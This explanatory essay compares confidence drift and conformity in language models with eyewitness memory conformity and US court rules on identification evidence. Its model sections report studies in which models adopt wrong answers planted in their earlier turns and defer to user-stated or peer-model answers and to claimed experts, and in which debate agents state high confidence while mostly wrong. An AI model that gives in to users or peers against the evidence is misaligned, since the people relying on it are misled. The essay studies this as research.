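In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) proposed that models systematically change their stated confidence as they build on their own replies. The preprint tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in two main ways. In one, the user followed a question with four requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" In the other, the model received the same question five times in separate conversations, so it had no access to its earlier answers.

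Harshavardhan predicted that confidence would rise in the continuous conversations. Claude's confidence instead fell by 3.2 points on average, while GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini's rose by 0.1. Only Claude's change was statistically significant. Almost all of the drop came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%.

These results come from very little data. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in the continuous conversations, so Claude's fall on open-ended questions is based on five questions. Each conversation also included one request for the model to say what it was most and least confident about, which could lead it to express doubts it would not otherwise have mentioned. According to the preprint, this request supplied the confidence ratings, but a single request can't provide ratings for both the first turn and the fifth.

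The statistics are also inconsistent. For Gemini's change in confidence, the test statistic is 0.38 in the abstract but 1.47 in the body. The effect size in the body is also 0.38, so the abstract may have reported it as the test statistic by mistake. Neither value is significant, but the error makes the other figures harder to trust. The effect size for Claude's change in calibration error is reported as 0.79, but the test result beside it implies 0.62.

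The calibration results have a more serious problem. In the separate conversations, Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 32.7 points on the first repetition to 0.5 on the second and stayed there. The preprint describes this as a natural improvement that self-anchoring prevents. But each repetition began in an empty conversation, so the model could not have learned from the previous one, and the order of the repetitions should make no difference. ECE also fell sharply for the other two models, which suggests a fault in the scoring or measurement.

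The open-ended questions may be the cause. They made up a third of the set and had no single correct answer, but Harshavardhan still scored the replies as right or wrong, while acknowledging that these accuracy scores may be noisy. If Gemini was almost certain of every reply, and the open-ended replies were all marked wrong and the rest right, ECE would be about 33 points. Marking the open-ended replies right instead would reduce ECE almost to zero without any change in the model.

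In the continuous conversations, Gemini's five ECE values were 33, 20, 33, 7 and 33 points. Only the first, third and last fit the preprint's description of ECE as flat. The preprint is therefore weak evidence for self-anchoring, though Claude's lower confidence after requests to elaborate may be worth testing with more questions.

### Information or the number of turns

A model's confidence should sometimes rise during a conversation. If a user describes an unknown city as Asian, then inland, then tropical, each clue rules out some cities, and a model that guesses Bogor should become more confident. To test whether confidence responds to such clues or only to the length of the conversation, an experiment has to add turns that contain no information.

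Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, used two guessing games, one about cities and one about objects, to test how an added turn changes a model's confidence. This is a different paper from the one that introduced MTCal. The researchers first built conversations in which one language model gave another a series of useful hints. They then took each conversation up to a certain turn and added either the next real hint or, as a placebo, an empty exchange such as "Is this a valid hint?" answered "Yes". They compared the model's confidence before and after the addition.

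The paper also introduced P(Sufficient), the probability the model gives that the clues rule out every other answer. P(True) concerns only whether the answer is true. After only "Asian" and "inland", a guess of Bogor could be right by luck, so P(True) might reasonably be higher than P(Sufficient).

The table shows the change in each measure in the city game, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | P(True), empty turn | P(True), real hint | P(Sufficient), empty turn | P(Sufficient), real hint |
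|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12 | +10 | +2 | +10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | +7 | −11 | +13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −4 | +10 | −21 | +4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +15 | +29 | −12 | −13 |

Confidence can rise with the number of turns alone, but this depends on the model and the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, an empty turn raised P(True) slightly more than a real hint did. In Qwen 2.5 72B, an empty turn raised it about half as much as a real hint. The other two models showed no such effect, and in the object game, empty turns usually lowered P(True).

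Zhang and colleagues prefer P(Sufficient) because it usually rose after real hints and did not rise much after empty ones. They see its fall after empty hints as a strength because it penalises useless hints. By the usual standard, though, an exchange without information shouldn't change confidence, so a 21-point fall is as unjustified as a 21-point rise. In Qwen 2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) fell about as much after a real hint as after an empty one, so it did not distinguish new information from a longer conversation. The model may have changed its guess after the real hint and become less sure of the new one.

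The models' confidence also depended on whether they received the same clues as a conversation or as a summary. When the researchers put all the clues into one summary, the models guessed about as accurately as they did from the full conversation. But Qwen 2.5 7B's average P(Sufficient) fell from 63 to 13 in the object game, and Llama 3.1 8B's P(True) fell from 81 to 52 in the city game.

These conversations contained hints but none of the model's own earlier guesses, so they show that added turns can change confidence even without an earlier answer. Studies such as Harshavardhan's add turns and earlier answers together, so they need a similar control to separate the two effects.

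### Earlier answers that are wrong

A bias towards earlier answers does the most harm when those answers are wrong. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns. The user asked the same question several times, got the same wrong answer each time, and then asked once more, without anyone pointing out the error.

On spatial reasoning problems, the planted errors reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%, about as much as a wrong answer suggested by the user (39%). On controversial questions, the models reversed their usual position in 28% of replies when the opposite view appeared in what looked like their own earlier turns, and in 18% when the user expressed it.

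Nam and colleagues also measured confidence by repeated sampling in seven small open models. They asked each multiple-choice question 50 times and calculated the entropy of the replies, which measures how widely they spread over the four options. Entropy is 2 if every option is equally common and 0 if all the replies are the same, so lower entropy means higher confidence. In Gemma 2 9B, entropy fell from 0.86 without planted answers to 0.46 after two, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten.

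The planted answer was chosen at random from the three wrong options, so about a third of the model's mistakes should have matched it if it had no influence. After ten repetitions, 99% of Gemma 2 9B's mistakes matched it. Correct answers in the context also reduced entropy, so the models became more certain whether the repeated answer was right or wrong.

These models were sticking to answers they had not actually given, which fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that it matters whether an answer appears to be the model's own. A model's real errors might have a different effect, and Nam and colleagues expect a stronger one, because the model already tends to make those errors. When they trained models on conversations with planted mistakes, the models became much better at ignoring such mistakes but did not reliably become better at correcting their own.

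Studies of real errors also find that models often keep them. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), users asked models to repair earlier answers. On answerable questions, the GPT model kept 72–73% of its wrong answers, while Claude kept 57–59% and corrected 12–24%. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced more than 70–90% of the errors in longer conversations to the model's previous replies. GPT-4o assigned the causes, so the figure depends on how accurately it did so. Keeping a wrong answer is also not always a sign of bias, since the model may be unable to produce the right one.

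Planted errors can affect a model's later work even when it has no specific earlier answer to repeat. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks with different numbers of mistakes planted in their history. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Since the length was the same, the drop in accuracy must have come from the planted mistakes rather than the number of turns. Larger models handled long tasks better but were still prone to this effect.

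A model can recognise an error and still be influenced by it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a wrong draft solution to a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24. In the cases where the model explicitly judged the draft incorrect, some models in Nvidia's Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B still performed much worse than it had without one.

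Deleting an error from the context would prevent the model from seeing and defending its earlier answer, but it also removes the information that the answer failed. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes a test of this problem in agents, which are models that act through other software. Deleting a failed step and trying again from a clean context made the agent repeat the failed action most often, and it did not complete more tasks.

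## How other witnesses, and other models, change confidence

A witness can also become surer because of what another witness tells her. After the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando, 16 witnesses viewed a lineup that included the police suspect, Barry George, and only one identified him. She then shared a taxi home with other witnesses and discussed her choice with them. One of them had not felt confident enough to identify anyone at the lineup, but after the ride felt "95% sure" that George was the man. A jury convicted George, but by August 2008 the courts had overturned the conviction.

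Wright, Memon and colleagues, in *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, use the case to illustrate memory conformity, in which part of one person's account becomes part of another's. Witnesses often discuss what they saw, which gives this a chance to happen. Gabbert, Wright and colleagues (2012), in *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses*, describe an Australian survey of students who had seen a crime. When there were several witnesses, 86% of the students said they had discussed the event with another witness. In a British survey of people who had just viewed a police lineup, most had seen the crime with other people present, and more than half of these had talked about it with another witness. Both surveys rely on what witnesses remember and are willing to admit, so the true figures could be higher.

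### Why a witness repeats someone else's account

A witness may repeat another person's account because she doesn't want to disagree, even though she thinks it is wrong. Psychologists call this normative influence. She may also repeat it because she trusts the other person's memory more than her own, which they call informational influence. In memory distortion, she hears a detail in conversation and later remembers it as something she saw.

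A 1996 experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman separated the wish to agree with others from trust in their answers. Participants picked a culprit from a lineup after hearing a wrong answer from a confederate, a researcher's helper posing as a participant. When the task was easy, people went along with the confederate more often if they thought the results were only pilot data than if they thought the police and courts would use them. When the task was hard, the opposite happened. People who knew the right answer were more willing to give a wrong one to avoid friction when little depended on it, while those who were unsure looked for help, especially when a mistake would be serious. The seriousness of a criminal case may therefore make witnesses with good memories less likely to conform and those with poor memories more likely to.

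Wright and three colleagues compared answers given in public with answers given in secret and found large conformity effects in both, so the wish to agree can't explain all memory conformity. In an interview, though, an adult in authority can make it very hard for a child to disagree. An interviewer in the McMartin preschool case in California asked a child about an alleged game. When the child did not remember it, the interviewer replied, "Everybody remembered that game."

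Trust depends on what a witness believes about the other person. In one experiment, pairs of people looked at pictures for the same length of time, but the researchers told one member of each pair that she had seen them for half as long as her partner. She was then more likely to adopt her partner's memories. In another, on a Florida beach, a man asked one person in a group for the time and walked away. A research assistant then showed a lineup without the man to two members of the group, one after the other. Among those who answered second, bystanders were more than twice as likely to conform as people who had spoken to him.

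Friends and romantic partners conform to each other more than strangers do. This may be because disagreeing with a friend is more awkward, or because people think their friends have better memories.

### Learning whom another witness chose

Thorley and Kumar (2017) point out that a witness can pick up another witness's errors directly, in conversation, or indirectly, as when a police officer passes on what someone else reported. Indirect messages are easier to study because the researcher can control what each witness hears.

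Luus and Wells (1994), in *The Malleability of Eyewitness Confidence*, staged 70 thefts, each in front of two people who did not know it was an experiment. The witnesses then viewed photographs separately. *Eyewitness confidence*, a dissertation evidently on the same experiment, adds that the thief was not in the photographs and that biased instructions led 96% of the witnesses to pick an innocent person. The researchers randomly gave each of these witnesses one of nine kinds of information about the other witness's decision, and then a confederate posing as a police officer questioned them.

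Witnesses who were told that the other person had made the same choice became more certain than those who were told nothing. Certainty fell sharply among witnesses who were told that the other person had chosen someone else or had said the thief was not there.

Some witnesses then heard a correction. For example, after hearing that the other witness agreed with them, they heard that she had actually picked someone else, or that nobody knew whom she had picked. With one exception, these corrections did not remove the original effect on confidence.

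Another witness's independent choice of the same face is evidence that it is the right face, so the first rise in certainty was at least partly reasonable. The rise still creates a problem in court, because jurors who hear from both witnesses will count their agreement twice. But once the researchers had withdrawn the message about the other witness, the witness no longer had any evidence for the increase, so whatever increase remained was malleability.

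Confidence dropped after another witness disagreed, even though negative feedback from an officer or experimenter usually has much less effect than praise. The other witness's disagreement may be harder to dismiss because she saw the same thief, but this experiment didn't compare the two sources. The 378 people who watched recordings of the witnesses found the more confident ones more credible.

Skagerberg and Wright later varied how many others agreed and who they were. Students watched a video of a phone theft and picked someone from a lineup that did not include the thief. The researchers then told them that either 97% or 4% of another group had made the same choice. When the group was said to be police officers, students who heard the higher figure were more certain of their choice and thought better of their own memories in general. The figure made no difference when the group was said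 to be schoolchildren, whose memories students generally distrust. Every student had picked an innocent person, so the officers' agreement made students more confident in a wrong choice.

### Pairs who saw different versions of a crime

Most witnesses hear each other's accounts in conversation, where either person may persuade the other. In 2000, Wright, Self and Justice gave pairs of people storybooks with 21 colour pictures of a crime. The books were identical except that the culprit had an accomplice in only one of them. Each person answered questions alone and rated their confidence, then talked with their partner and answered again. The pairs disagreed about the accomplice at first, but most agreed after the discussion, and the more confident person usually persuaded the other. Both people could have been right about their own books, so confidence could not have shown whose memory was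 better.

According to Gabbert and colleagues, the same thing probably happened in the investigation of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Three employees were in the shop when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used. One confidently described a second man with him. The other two did not describe an accomplice at first but later claimed to remember one, and the police began a costly search. Several months later, the confident employee acknowledged he might have been recalling a different customer. The witnesses testified that they had discussed their memories before investigators questioned them.

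*Memory conformity* (Gabbert, Memon and Allan, 2003) measured how often people adopt details in this way. The two members of each pair watched different videos of the same crime, each with details the other lacked. Some pairs discussed the event and others could not. Everyone then recalled it alone. Of those who had discussed it, 71% reported at least one detail they had only heard from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

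A detail passed on in this way may be true, and discussion can have benefits. *When Discussion Between Eyewitnesses Helps Memory* found that pairs who repeated, restated and elaborated on each other's remarks reported significantly more about a violent event. But a witness can't confirm a detail she never saw, even if it is accurate.

### Mistaking what was heard for what was seen

People often don't know that a detail came from someone else. In one of the experiments that Gabbert and colleagues review, participants reread their written accounts and marked anything they remembered hearing from their partner but not seeing. They marked only about half of the details they had taken from their partner, and thought they had seen most of the rest. In a similar experiment by Paterson and colleagues, participants interviewed a week after the discussion identified the source correctly only 43% of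 the time.

Conversation is especially likely to make witnesses confuse what they heard with what they saw. They often talk about the crime at the scene, minutes after it happened, so their memory of the conversation resembles their memory of the event in content, time and place.

The confusion makes warnings unreliable. A week after a discussion, Paterson and colleagues told half of their participants that the other witness might have misled them. Of those warned, 28% still reported at least one false detail, compared with 32% of the others. A warning straight after the discussion did not help significantly either. Bodner, Musch and Azad had more success when they told people, in the same session as the event and the discussion, to leave out anything they did not also remember seeing, but some conformity remained. In *Can a witness report hearsay evidence unintentionally?*, Paterson, Kemp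 and McIntyre (2011) found that neither warnings nor instructions to consider the source reduced the effect, and suggested that the memories themselves may have changed.

A witness who agreed only to be polite, or who knows she is relying on somebody else's memory, could follow such a warning. But a witness who sincerely remembers seeing an accomplice has no reason to leave him out. Her confidence may reflect a vivid memory that came from the conversation.

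### Why two witnesses who have talked are not two sources

Agreement between witnesses is persuasive because two people seem unlikely to make the same mistake. An invented example shows how much this depends on the witnesses deciding independently. Police investigate 1,000 suspects, of whom 200 are guilty. A witness who decides alone identifies a guilty suspect 50% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. The table shows how often a suspect is guilty when one witness identifies him and when two do.

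| Identifications | Guilty suspects | Innocent suspects | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One witness | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Two, deciding independently | 50 | 2 | 96% |
| Two, half of the second witnesses copy the first | 75 | 21 | 78% |
| Two, the second always copies the first | 100 | 40 | 71% |

If the second witness always copies the first, her identification adds no evidence, even though the jury now hears from two people. If she copies half the time, it adds a little. The jury can't tell from the testimony alone how likely she was to copy, and she may not know either. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend that police ask witnesses whether they have talked to each other and, if they have, stop treating their memories as independent evidence.

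Two witnesses who have never met can still make mistakes that aren't independent. If an innocent suspect looks very much like the culprit, both may pick him because of the resemblance.

### Models that see other models' answers

Shared causes of error matter even more for language models, because developers often run several copies of one model together. In a multi-agent debate, several models, or agents, answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. Developers hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes, but copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes in their first answers.

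In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model answered alone and then again after being told that several other models unanimously favoured a different answer. Models that changed their answers mostly switched to the group's. If the message had only made them doubt themselves, their new answers should have been spread over the other options.

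The same models also corrected some of their errors when the group was right. As the paper's title indicates, methods for reducing conformity make models better at resisting peers who are wrong but less open to peers who are right. Lee found a similar tradeoff when trying to stop a model from giving in to users.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) examines what happens when the group is divided. Each model saw answers from seven peers, and the researchers increased the number of allies, or peers who did not support the wrong answer. The table shows how often models of each size conformed to the wrong answer. Size is given in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

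| Allies among the seven peers | Small (up to 4) | Medium (7–14) | Large (27 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Larger models conformed less at every point, and they became more independent with each ally. The first ally did not help small and medium models, but according to the paper, a single ally is enough to help people resist the group. The paper concludes that the smaller models give up a wrong answer only once it is outnumbered.

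That rule doesn't quite fit the results. With three allies, the wrong answer still led four to three, but conformity fell by about 40% in the small models and almost half in the medium ones. If the model's own first answer also counts, three allies make a tie, which would fit these figures better. The small group contained only two models, so its percentages may not hold for others.

Counting votes works well when the voters make independent mistakes. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and nine peers, each right 60% of the time, all prefer the other. If their errors are independent, the model's confidence should fall to 9%. If the nine always agree with each other, they provide only as much evidence as one peer, and the model's confidence should fall only to 73%. A model that merely counts the peers would treat their answers as independent, as the jury did with the witnesses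 who had talked to each other.

Debate adds to this problem because each round makes the agents' answers depend more on one another. According to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), several recent studies find that the gains from debate are unstable and often come from combining the agents' answers rather than from their exchange of arguments. A developer could get the benefit of combining answers by taking a vote before the agents see each other's answers, much as a detective can interview witnesses separately.

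### Claimed expertise and stated confidence

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested whether the source of other answers affects a model's own. Models answered yes-or-no questions about facts, reasoning and ethics after reading a line such as "5 experts answered YES". The line attributed the answer to one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models. Each group was unanimous, and each type of group was right half the time. The main finding was that human experts influenced the models' answers more than other LLMs did.

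The labels had no connection with accuracy in the experiment, so preferring experts could not have made the models more accurate, but the models had no way to detect this. Outside an experiment, experts are usually more reliable than friends, and ignoring the difference would be a mistake. The result therefore resembles the students' response to police officers and children. In both cases the label is a sensible reason to trust a source, but anyone can attach it to a wrong answer.

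In debates between models, stated confidence is often a poor guide to which agent is right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports debates between copies of the same model. Qwen agents with right answers were on average only 1.6 points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those with wrong answers. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every agent stated the same confidence, so the agents could not have used it to decide whom to believe.

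Different models vary more. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) describes debates in which GPT-4o mini and a model called Phi exchanged confidence scores. When Phi corrected GPT-4o mini, Phi's confidence was 81.0 and GPT-4o mini's was 71.6. The more confident person also usually prevailed in the storybook experiment, but Phi was right in these cases and may have given the better argument, so they don't show that its confidence persuaded GPT-4o mini. The paper also found that unadjusted confidence scores often failed to show which of two disagreeing models was right, but adjusting them did not consistently make the debates more accurate.

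To isolate the effect of a peer's confidence, researchers would have to change only that confidence and keep the peer's answer and argument the same. Allan and Gabbert did something similar with people in 2008, using both accurate and misleading details, and found that the speaker's confidence could change how persuasive a detail was. Models may need training to use a peer's confidence well. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that agents may ignore one another's confidence or react to it inappropriately, and proposes training them to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence other agents state.

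### Confidence after a debate

The most extreme result in *The Cost of Consensus* comes from Ministral on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems. During debate, its agents were on average 98.1% confident but 14.4% accurate. This doesn't show that debate caused the overconfidence, because a model can be almost as overconfident alone. Comparing debate with agents revising their own answers in isolation is more informative. Llama agents working alone were 9.3 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. In debate the difference fell to 7.4 points, which made confidence slightly less useful for finding errors.

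*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), by contrast, found that confidence discriminated better between right and wrong answers in the second round than before it. Its agents judged whether source documents supported a claim. Before the second round, the AUROC of their confidence was 0.535, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. In the second round it was 0.606. Even so, answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or above were right only about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers between 0.6 and 0.7.

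An agent's confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with its confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether its answer was right. The paper takes this to mean that debate preserves confidence more than it aligns it with accuracy. An agent that has learned nothing new should keep the same confidence. Stability is a problem here because the first-round ratings contained so little information about accuracy. The correlation between rounds also doesn't show whether confidence rose overall.

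It is therefore less certain for models than for witnesses that agreement raises confidence without raising accuracy. Luus and Wells randomly assigned agreement or disagreement to witnesses who had already made a mistake, and compared both groups with witnesses who heard nothing. In a debate, however, agents agree more often on easy questions, where higher confidence may be justified. The closest equivalent to the witness experiment is Kumaran and colleagues' test with one invented adviser. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to agreement about as much as it should have. A larger group of agreeing copies could still mislead a model that treated them as independent.

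### Which of the human reasons applies to models

Trust in the other source has the clearest counterpart in models. Witnesses respond to how confident a partner is and how well the partner saw the crime, and models respond to how many others give an answer and who they are said to be. Models may be estimating how reliable those sources are, but this is an inference. They could also have learned that a frequent answer, or one that follows the word "experts", is likely to be written next.

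There is less evidence that models conform to other models to avoid disagreement. In people, an ally makes dissent less lonely, which may be why one is enough. A first ally made little difference to the smaller models, which looks more like the result of counting answers than of social discomfort. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, making the agents anonymous changed accuracy by at most two points on three sets of questions, so there was little sign that it mattered which agent had spoken. Neither result rules out a tendency to agree with whoever is in the conversation. Researchers could test for this tendency as psychologists do, by comparing the answers a model gives when the group will see them with those it gives when the group won't.

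Memory distortion has no obvious counterpart in AI models while the whole debate remains in the context, because each statement is still there with its speaker's label, whereas a person has no such transcript to check. But if software condenses a long discussion into a summary, the labels can disappear. A later agent might then treat one agent's guess as an established fact, much as a witness remembers seeing what she only heard. This risk is plausible but is not a finding from these experiments. Tran cites a study by Sarkar and colleagues in which one model's assertion changed another's internal representation of whether a statement was true. That shift could be the start of a similar error, or just the result of one model accepting the other's claim.

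## How courts and police came to treat eyewitness confidence

A detective's praise, a second lineup or a conversation with another witness can make a witness more certain by the time she testifies. American judges have to decide whether the jury should hear her identification and what to tell jurors about her certainty. The federal rule comes from two U.S. Supreme Court decisions, *Neil v. Biggers* (1972) and *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), both issued at least two decades before the first experiments on feedback to witnesses. Some state courts have since replaced the rule. Psychologists have urged police to record a witness's confidence before anyone can influence it.

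### The cases before Biggers

In 1967 the Supreme Court decided three identification cases on the same day. Two concerned a defendant's right to have a lawyer at a lineup held after indictment. In the third, *Stovall v. Denno*, police had taken a murder suspect to the hospital room of the victim's wife, whom the attacker had also wounded. The Court allowed her identification because nobody knew how long she would live and she could not go to a police station. But it accepted that an unnecessarily suggestive procedure could violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal proceedings.

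By 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court had found such a violation only once, in *Foster v. California*. The manager of a robbed office did not identify Foster at a first lineup, even though it was suggestive. Police then brought the two men face to face, and the manager made a tentative identification. At a second lineup he was definite. The Court ruled out all these identifications because the procedure had made them "all but inevitable". Foster's lawyers could show how the manager's certainty had grown, because his earlier hesitation was on record.

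### The five factors

In January 1965 a youth with a butcher knife seized a woman in her home in Tennessee, walked her to a wood and raped her. Over the next seven months she viewed suspects, some in lineups and some alone, and 30 to 40 photographs. She said one man in a photograph had features similar to her attacker's, but she identified nobody. In August the police held a showup, in which two detectives walked a suspect named Biggers past her and had him say "shut up or I'll kill you". The police said they had found nobody similar enough to him for a lineup. She identified Biggers, and a jury convicted him.

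Two lower federal courts held that the showup violated due process. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that a jury may hear an identification from a suggestive procedure if the identification is reliable "under the totality of the circumstances". It listed five factors for judging this:

1. the witness's opportunity to view the criminal during the crime
2. how much attention the witness paid
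3. the accuracy of the witness's earlier description
4. how certain the witness was at the confrontation, meaning the lineup or showup
5. the time between the crime and the confrontation

The woman had spent up to half an hour with her attacker and faced him under artificial light and a full moon. The Court acknowledged that a seven-month gap would usually count heavily against an identification. But she had rejected every earlier suspect, which the Court took as a sign that she was not easily swayed by suggestion. Her rejections do suggest that she was not quick to choose, but they could not rule out that Biggers merely looked more like the attacker than the others had.

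Judges could apply the factors very differently. The federal trial judge had found that the victim did not get a good view and could not describe her attacker well. The Supreme Court reviewed largely the same record and concluded that her view was unusually good and her description more thorough than most.

The factor concerns certainty at the confrontation, but the Court relied on what she said later. She testified at the trial that she had "no doubt", and she said at a federal hearing years afterward that she did not think she could ever forget his face. The opinion quotes no confidence statement written down at the showup.

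### Weighing reliability against suggestion

The witness in *Manson* was Jimmy Glover, an undercover police officer. On a May evening in 1970, he knocked on an apartment door in Hartford, Connecticut, and bought heroin through a gap of 12 to 18 inches. Minutes later he described the seller to two colleagues. One of them, D'Onofrio, thought of a man named Brathwaite, whom he had seen several times, and left a police photograph of him in Glover's office. Two days later, while alone, Glover looked at the photograph and identified Brathwaite as the seller. His identification was the only evidence tying Brathwaite to the sale.

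Connecticut conceded that showing a single photograph had been suggestive and unnecessary. The question was whether judges should exclude every identification that police had obtained by unnecessary suggestion, or admit those that were reliable enough despite it.

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that both approaches would help keep unreliable identifications from juries, but that automatic exclusion would also keep out reliable ones. It thought automatic exclusion would deter the police more, but expected the second approach to deter them too, since they would fear losing evidence. Automatic exclusion would also sometimes let guilty people go free. The Court therefore chose the second approach and called reliability "the linchpin". Under this approach, a judge weighs the five factors against "the corrupting effect of the suggestive identification itself", and the jury hears the identification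 unless there is "a very substantial likelihood of irreparable misidentification".

Glover's identification easily passed the test. The majority found that he had looked at the seller for two to three minutes from within two feet, that a trained officer would pay close attention, and that his description was detailed. As in *Biggers*, the evidence of certainty came from the trial, where Glover testified eight months after the sale that there was "no question whatsoever" that the photograph showed the seller. The majority accepted that an array of similar-looking people would have been better, but left juries to decide how much its absence mattered.

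In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall called a witness's certainty "worthless as an indicator that he is correct" and said he could not imagine Glover, a state employee giving key evidence for the state, admitting doubt at trial. Marshall was right to distrust this testimony. But laboratory research has since shown that certainty can be very informative when a witness first expresses it at a fair lineup.

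Marshall also estimated how long Glover had seen the seller. The two exchanged only a few short sentences, so he thought they might have faced each other for only 15 or 20 seconds. Glover would have looked away to hand over the money and take the drugs. The majority's estimate, which came from Glover's own testimony, was about ten times as long.

One of Marshall's arguments now looks weaker than his others. He thought automatic exclusion would do prosecutors little harm, because they could arrange a second, scrupulously fair lineup and use that identification instead. The argument for testing a witness only once implies that they can't, since the witness would bring a memory of the photograph to the new lineup. Excluding the tainted identification might therefore leave prosecutors with no usable identification from that witness, and that possibility strengthens the majority's objection to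 automatic exclusion.

The federal test did not protect Ronald Cotton. According to *Eyewitness Errors and Wrongful Convictions* (2010), the identification procedures in his case complied fully with the Supreme Court's rulings.

### How suggestion helps an identification pass the test

In 2009 Gary Wells and Deah Quinlivan argued that the *Manson* test has a circular flaw. The test has the judge weigh reliability against suggestion, which assumes that the two are independent. But three of the five reliability factors (certainty, view and attention) usually rest on what the witness reports, and confirming feedback inflates all three. The suggestive conduct the defendant is challenging therefore helps the prosecution show that the identification was reliable.

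To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose judges are impressed by any report at least one standard deviation above the average for witnesses who received no feedback, and that reports follow bell curves of equal width. These assumptions are invented, but the shifts caused by praise come from the 2014 analysis of feedback experiments.

| Witness's report | Impressive without praise | Impressive with praise |
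|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 16% | 49% |
| Quality of view | 16% | 34% |
| Attention paid | 16% | 30% |

Wells and Quinlivan's argument also undermines the majority's hope that its test would deter police. Officers have less reason to fear that a court will exclude an identification if police suggestion also makes it look reliable.

A defender of the test could reply that it also includes factors that praise can't change, such as the recorded number of days between the crime and the lineup, or a description an officer wrote down before any suggestion. Judges can also assess a witness's view without relying on the witness, by measuring distances, checking the lighting, or timing a conversation as Marshall did. These methods reduce the flaw, but only when judges use them in place of the witness's own estimates.

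Even the reasons for trusting a witness's description can be circular. In *Manson*, the federal trial judge thought Glover's description more reliable because D'Onofrio had used it to pick out a photograph that Glover then identified. But any photograph D'Onofrio chose would have fitted the description, and showing Glover only one suggested that the man in it was guilty. The appeals court thought the description could have applied to hundreds of black men in Hartford. Marshall called the case a perfect example of an investigator and a witness "bolstering each other's inadequate knowledge".

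It would also help if judges read the certainty factor literally and considered only the certainty a witness expressed at the confrontation, before feedback. Wixted and Wells recommend this measure. It would not have solved the problem in *Manson*, because the single photograph was suggestive before Glover made any choice.

### What psychologists told the courts about confidence

For years, psychologists criticised the certainty factor more broadly. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) wrote that considerable research contradicted the Supreme Court's view of certainty. They cited a 1984 review by Wells and Murray in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy.

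They also cited surveys in which 56% of jurors, 73% of police officers and 75% of prosecutors, but only 40% of defence lawyers, shared the Court's view that confident witnesses tend to be more accurate. Later research on accuracy at each level of confidence shows that the jurors were partly right. A judge relying on the earlier correlation studies would have corrected them by saying that confidence is a poor guide. The jurors' more serious mistake was to treat confidence in court like confidence at the lineup.

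Legal scholars also criticized the federal test. *Eyewitness Identifications and State Courts* argues that it has "utterly failed" to protect defendants against suggestive procedures, and that exonerations have led to little reform by legislatures or police. State supreme courts could act on their own. In *Manson*, Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority, wrote that the Constitution left states free to experiment with new rules, and Marshall pointed out that state courts could interpret their own constitutions more strictly.

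### Henderson in New Jersey

The New Jersey Supreme Court did so in *State v. Henderson* (2011). A witness to a killing had narrowed a photo array to two pictures and said he was not completely sure. After two investigators spoke to him, he identified Larry Henderson. On appeal, the court paused the case and appointed a retired judge, Geoffrey Gaulkin, as special master to gather evidence and report back. Gaulkin heard seven experts and received more than 200 published studies.

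His report convinced the court that the *Manson* test did not give enough protection. According to Trenary (2013), the main complaint is that the test leaves out most of the system and estimator variables that researchers have identified. The court replaced the five factors with two longer lists. The system variables include whether the officer knew who the suspect was, the instructions, the choice of fillers, feedback, repeated viewings and whether anyone recorded the witness's confidence. The estimator variables include stress, lighting, distance, the presence of a weapon and a difference in race between the witness and the culprit.

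Under the new procedure, a defendant who wants a pretrial hearing must first produce some evidence of suggestion, usually connected with a system variable. The prosecution must then offer evidence that the identification is reliable, and the judge considers both lists. The defendant still has the final burden of proving a very substantial likelihood of irreparable misidentification, the same demanding standard as in *Manson*. The court expected judges to exclude few identifications.

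The ruling therefore more often affects what happens after the jury hears the identification. The court ordered detailed jury instructions that explain the variables relevant to the case, and judges began using them in 2012. Because *Henderson* rests on the state constitution, it binds only New Jersey's courts.

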